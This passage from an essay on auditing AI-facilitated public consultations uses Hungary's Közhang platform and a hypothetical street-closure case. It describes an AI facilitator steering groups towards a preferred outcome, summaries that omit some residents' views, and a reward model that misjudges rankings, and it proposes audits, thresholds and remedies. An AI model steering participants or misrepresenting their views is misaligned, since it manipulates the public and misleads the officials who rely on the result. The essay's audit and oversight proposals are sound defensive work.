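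The background material also shapes the answers. Szabados warned that slanted information could make Közhang resemble the previous government's "national consultations", only less obviously. The auditor could compare the material with a separate consultation that a ministry held on the same subject. infoGyőr's *Lezárult a közmédia jövőjéről indított szakmai egyeztetés* (2026) reports that the ministry's consultation drew 125 written submissions and that its summary deliberately left disagreements unresolved. The ministry mainly consulted organisations, so different percentages would prove little. But an important dispute that appears in the submissions and nowhere in Közhang's material would be worth investigating.

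Access is the first problem because a private company operates Közhang. Hungary already has a law on public consultation, but Amnesty saw no sign that the government planned to adapt it to Közhang. Unless the company has a contract with the state that requires an audit, it can decline one. The government still has leverage because it can refuse to consider results submitted without the records.

### An audit of a consultation that changes nothing

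Mihalik thinks the main question about Közhang is the political one of whether anyone will act on what people say. The platform gives participants no power to decide, unlike the participatory budgets that some Hungarian towns have introduced. Kolozsi (2026) reports in *Jámbor András szerint átláthatatlan a Közhang* that András Jámbor, a critic of the platform, called it opaque, and that it was unclear how a private platform connected to state decisions.

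An audit could make this worse. A certificate that the AI fairly summarised 16,000 opinions can make a consultation seem democratic even if the government had already made up its mind. Residents may then spend their evenings on the next consultation because the last one passed its audit.

One reply is that refusing to audit doesn't stop a government from using the result to claim that thousands of people agree with it, and without an audit nobody can check. This answers concerns about the summary's accuracy but not the complaint about influence.

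It is better to audit a deliberation's influence on decisions as well. Weinberg proposes tracking participants' recommendations against later decisions and recording how officials weighed or discarded each one. The Közhang results went to a public media board and the broadcaster's new leaders only after those leaders had been chosen, so the results could influence programmes and budgets but not the choice of leaders. The ministry, by contrast, published its summary before the selection so that candidates could respond to it.

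A list of adopted recommendations can still make the organiser look more responsive than it was. *Delta*, a science show, was the programme that the most participants (18%) wanted to keep, but the broadcaster might have kept it anyway. To measure influence, the auditor needs to know what officials planned beforehand. On Mill Street, the council could publish a draft decision before the consultation opens. If the final decision is identical, the council should have to explain why none of the objections changed it. There may be a good reason, such as residents agreeing with the draft.

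The auditor can also state the consultation's level on the first page of the report, for example "Level 1: the council was free to ignore this result." If the council advertised a stronger commitment, the auditor should refuse to certify the consultation as a whole, even if the AI performed well.

### Correct, rerun or discard

If the audit finds steering, whether the council can repair the result depends on where the steering began, because everything before that point may still be usable.

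| Finding | What is still usable | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The summary omits the shopkeepers' point about vans | All the comments | Correct the text |
| The reward model misjudged older residents' rankings | The opinions and candidate statements | Repeat the vote with residents' real rankings |
| Every candidate statement favoured closure | The opinions | Draft new candidates and repeat the later steps |
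| The facilitator moved groups towards closure | Private answers from before the discussion | Discard the groups' conclusions |

Correcting a summary takes little work, but the people whose views were misrepresented should approve the new wording. Weinberg recommends returning every AI summary to participants before it goes to decision-makers. Some tools already allow this. According to Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), Dembrane, which transcribes small-group conversations, can show people its analysis while they are still in the room so that they can challenge it. The shopkeepers who had to leave early would need another chance to review it.

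A rerun must have its settings fixed in advance and happen only once, or the council could keep going until it liked the answer.

Rerunning the discussion doesn't work when the AI has changed what residents think, because they would start from their changed opinions. The council could recruit new groups or rely on the private answers residents gave before the discussion, although those answers lack whatever people learned from each other.

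Not every lean justifies such a drastic step. Suppose 57% of residents support a weekend closure in the final vote, and the auditor estimates that the AI raised support by between 3 and 9 percentage points. Without the AI, support would have been between 48% and 54%, so the council can't claim a majority. If the final vote had been 64%, support without the AI would still have been at least 55%, so the council could keep the conclusion and publish the corrected range.

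The company shouldn't choose the remedy, since it would pay for a rerun. The auditor has the evidence but no mandate to decide about the street, so the council has to choose. But the council may be tempted to discard a result it dislikes over a trivial fault, or to excuse a serious fault in one it likes. The contract should therefore state the thresholds and remedies before anyone votes. The auditor would determine whether the AI had crossed the thresholds, and the council would have to apply the agreed remedy or vote in public to depart from it. At level 2 of the Democracy Levels, a finding of steering could be one of the fixed grounds for a veto.

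Some faults affect other towns too. If the bias comes from the company's prompt, the company should correct it for every client and tell the councils that have already used that prompt. If the bias comes from the underlying model, the auditor should inform the developer and publish the test so that other towns can run it before they open their own consultations.
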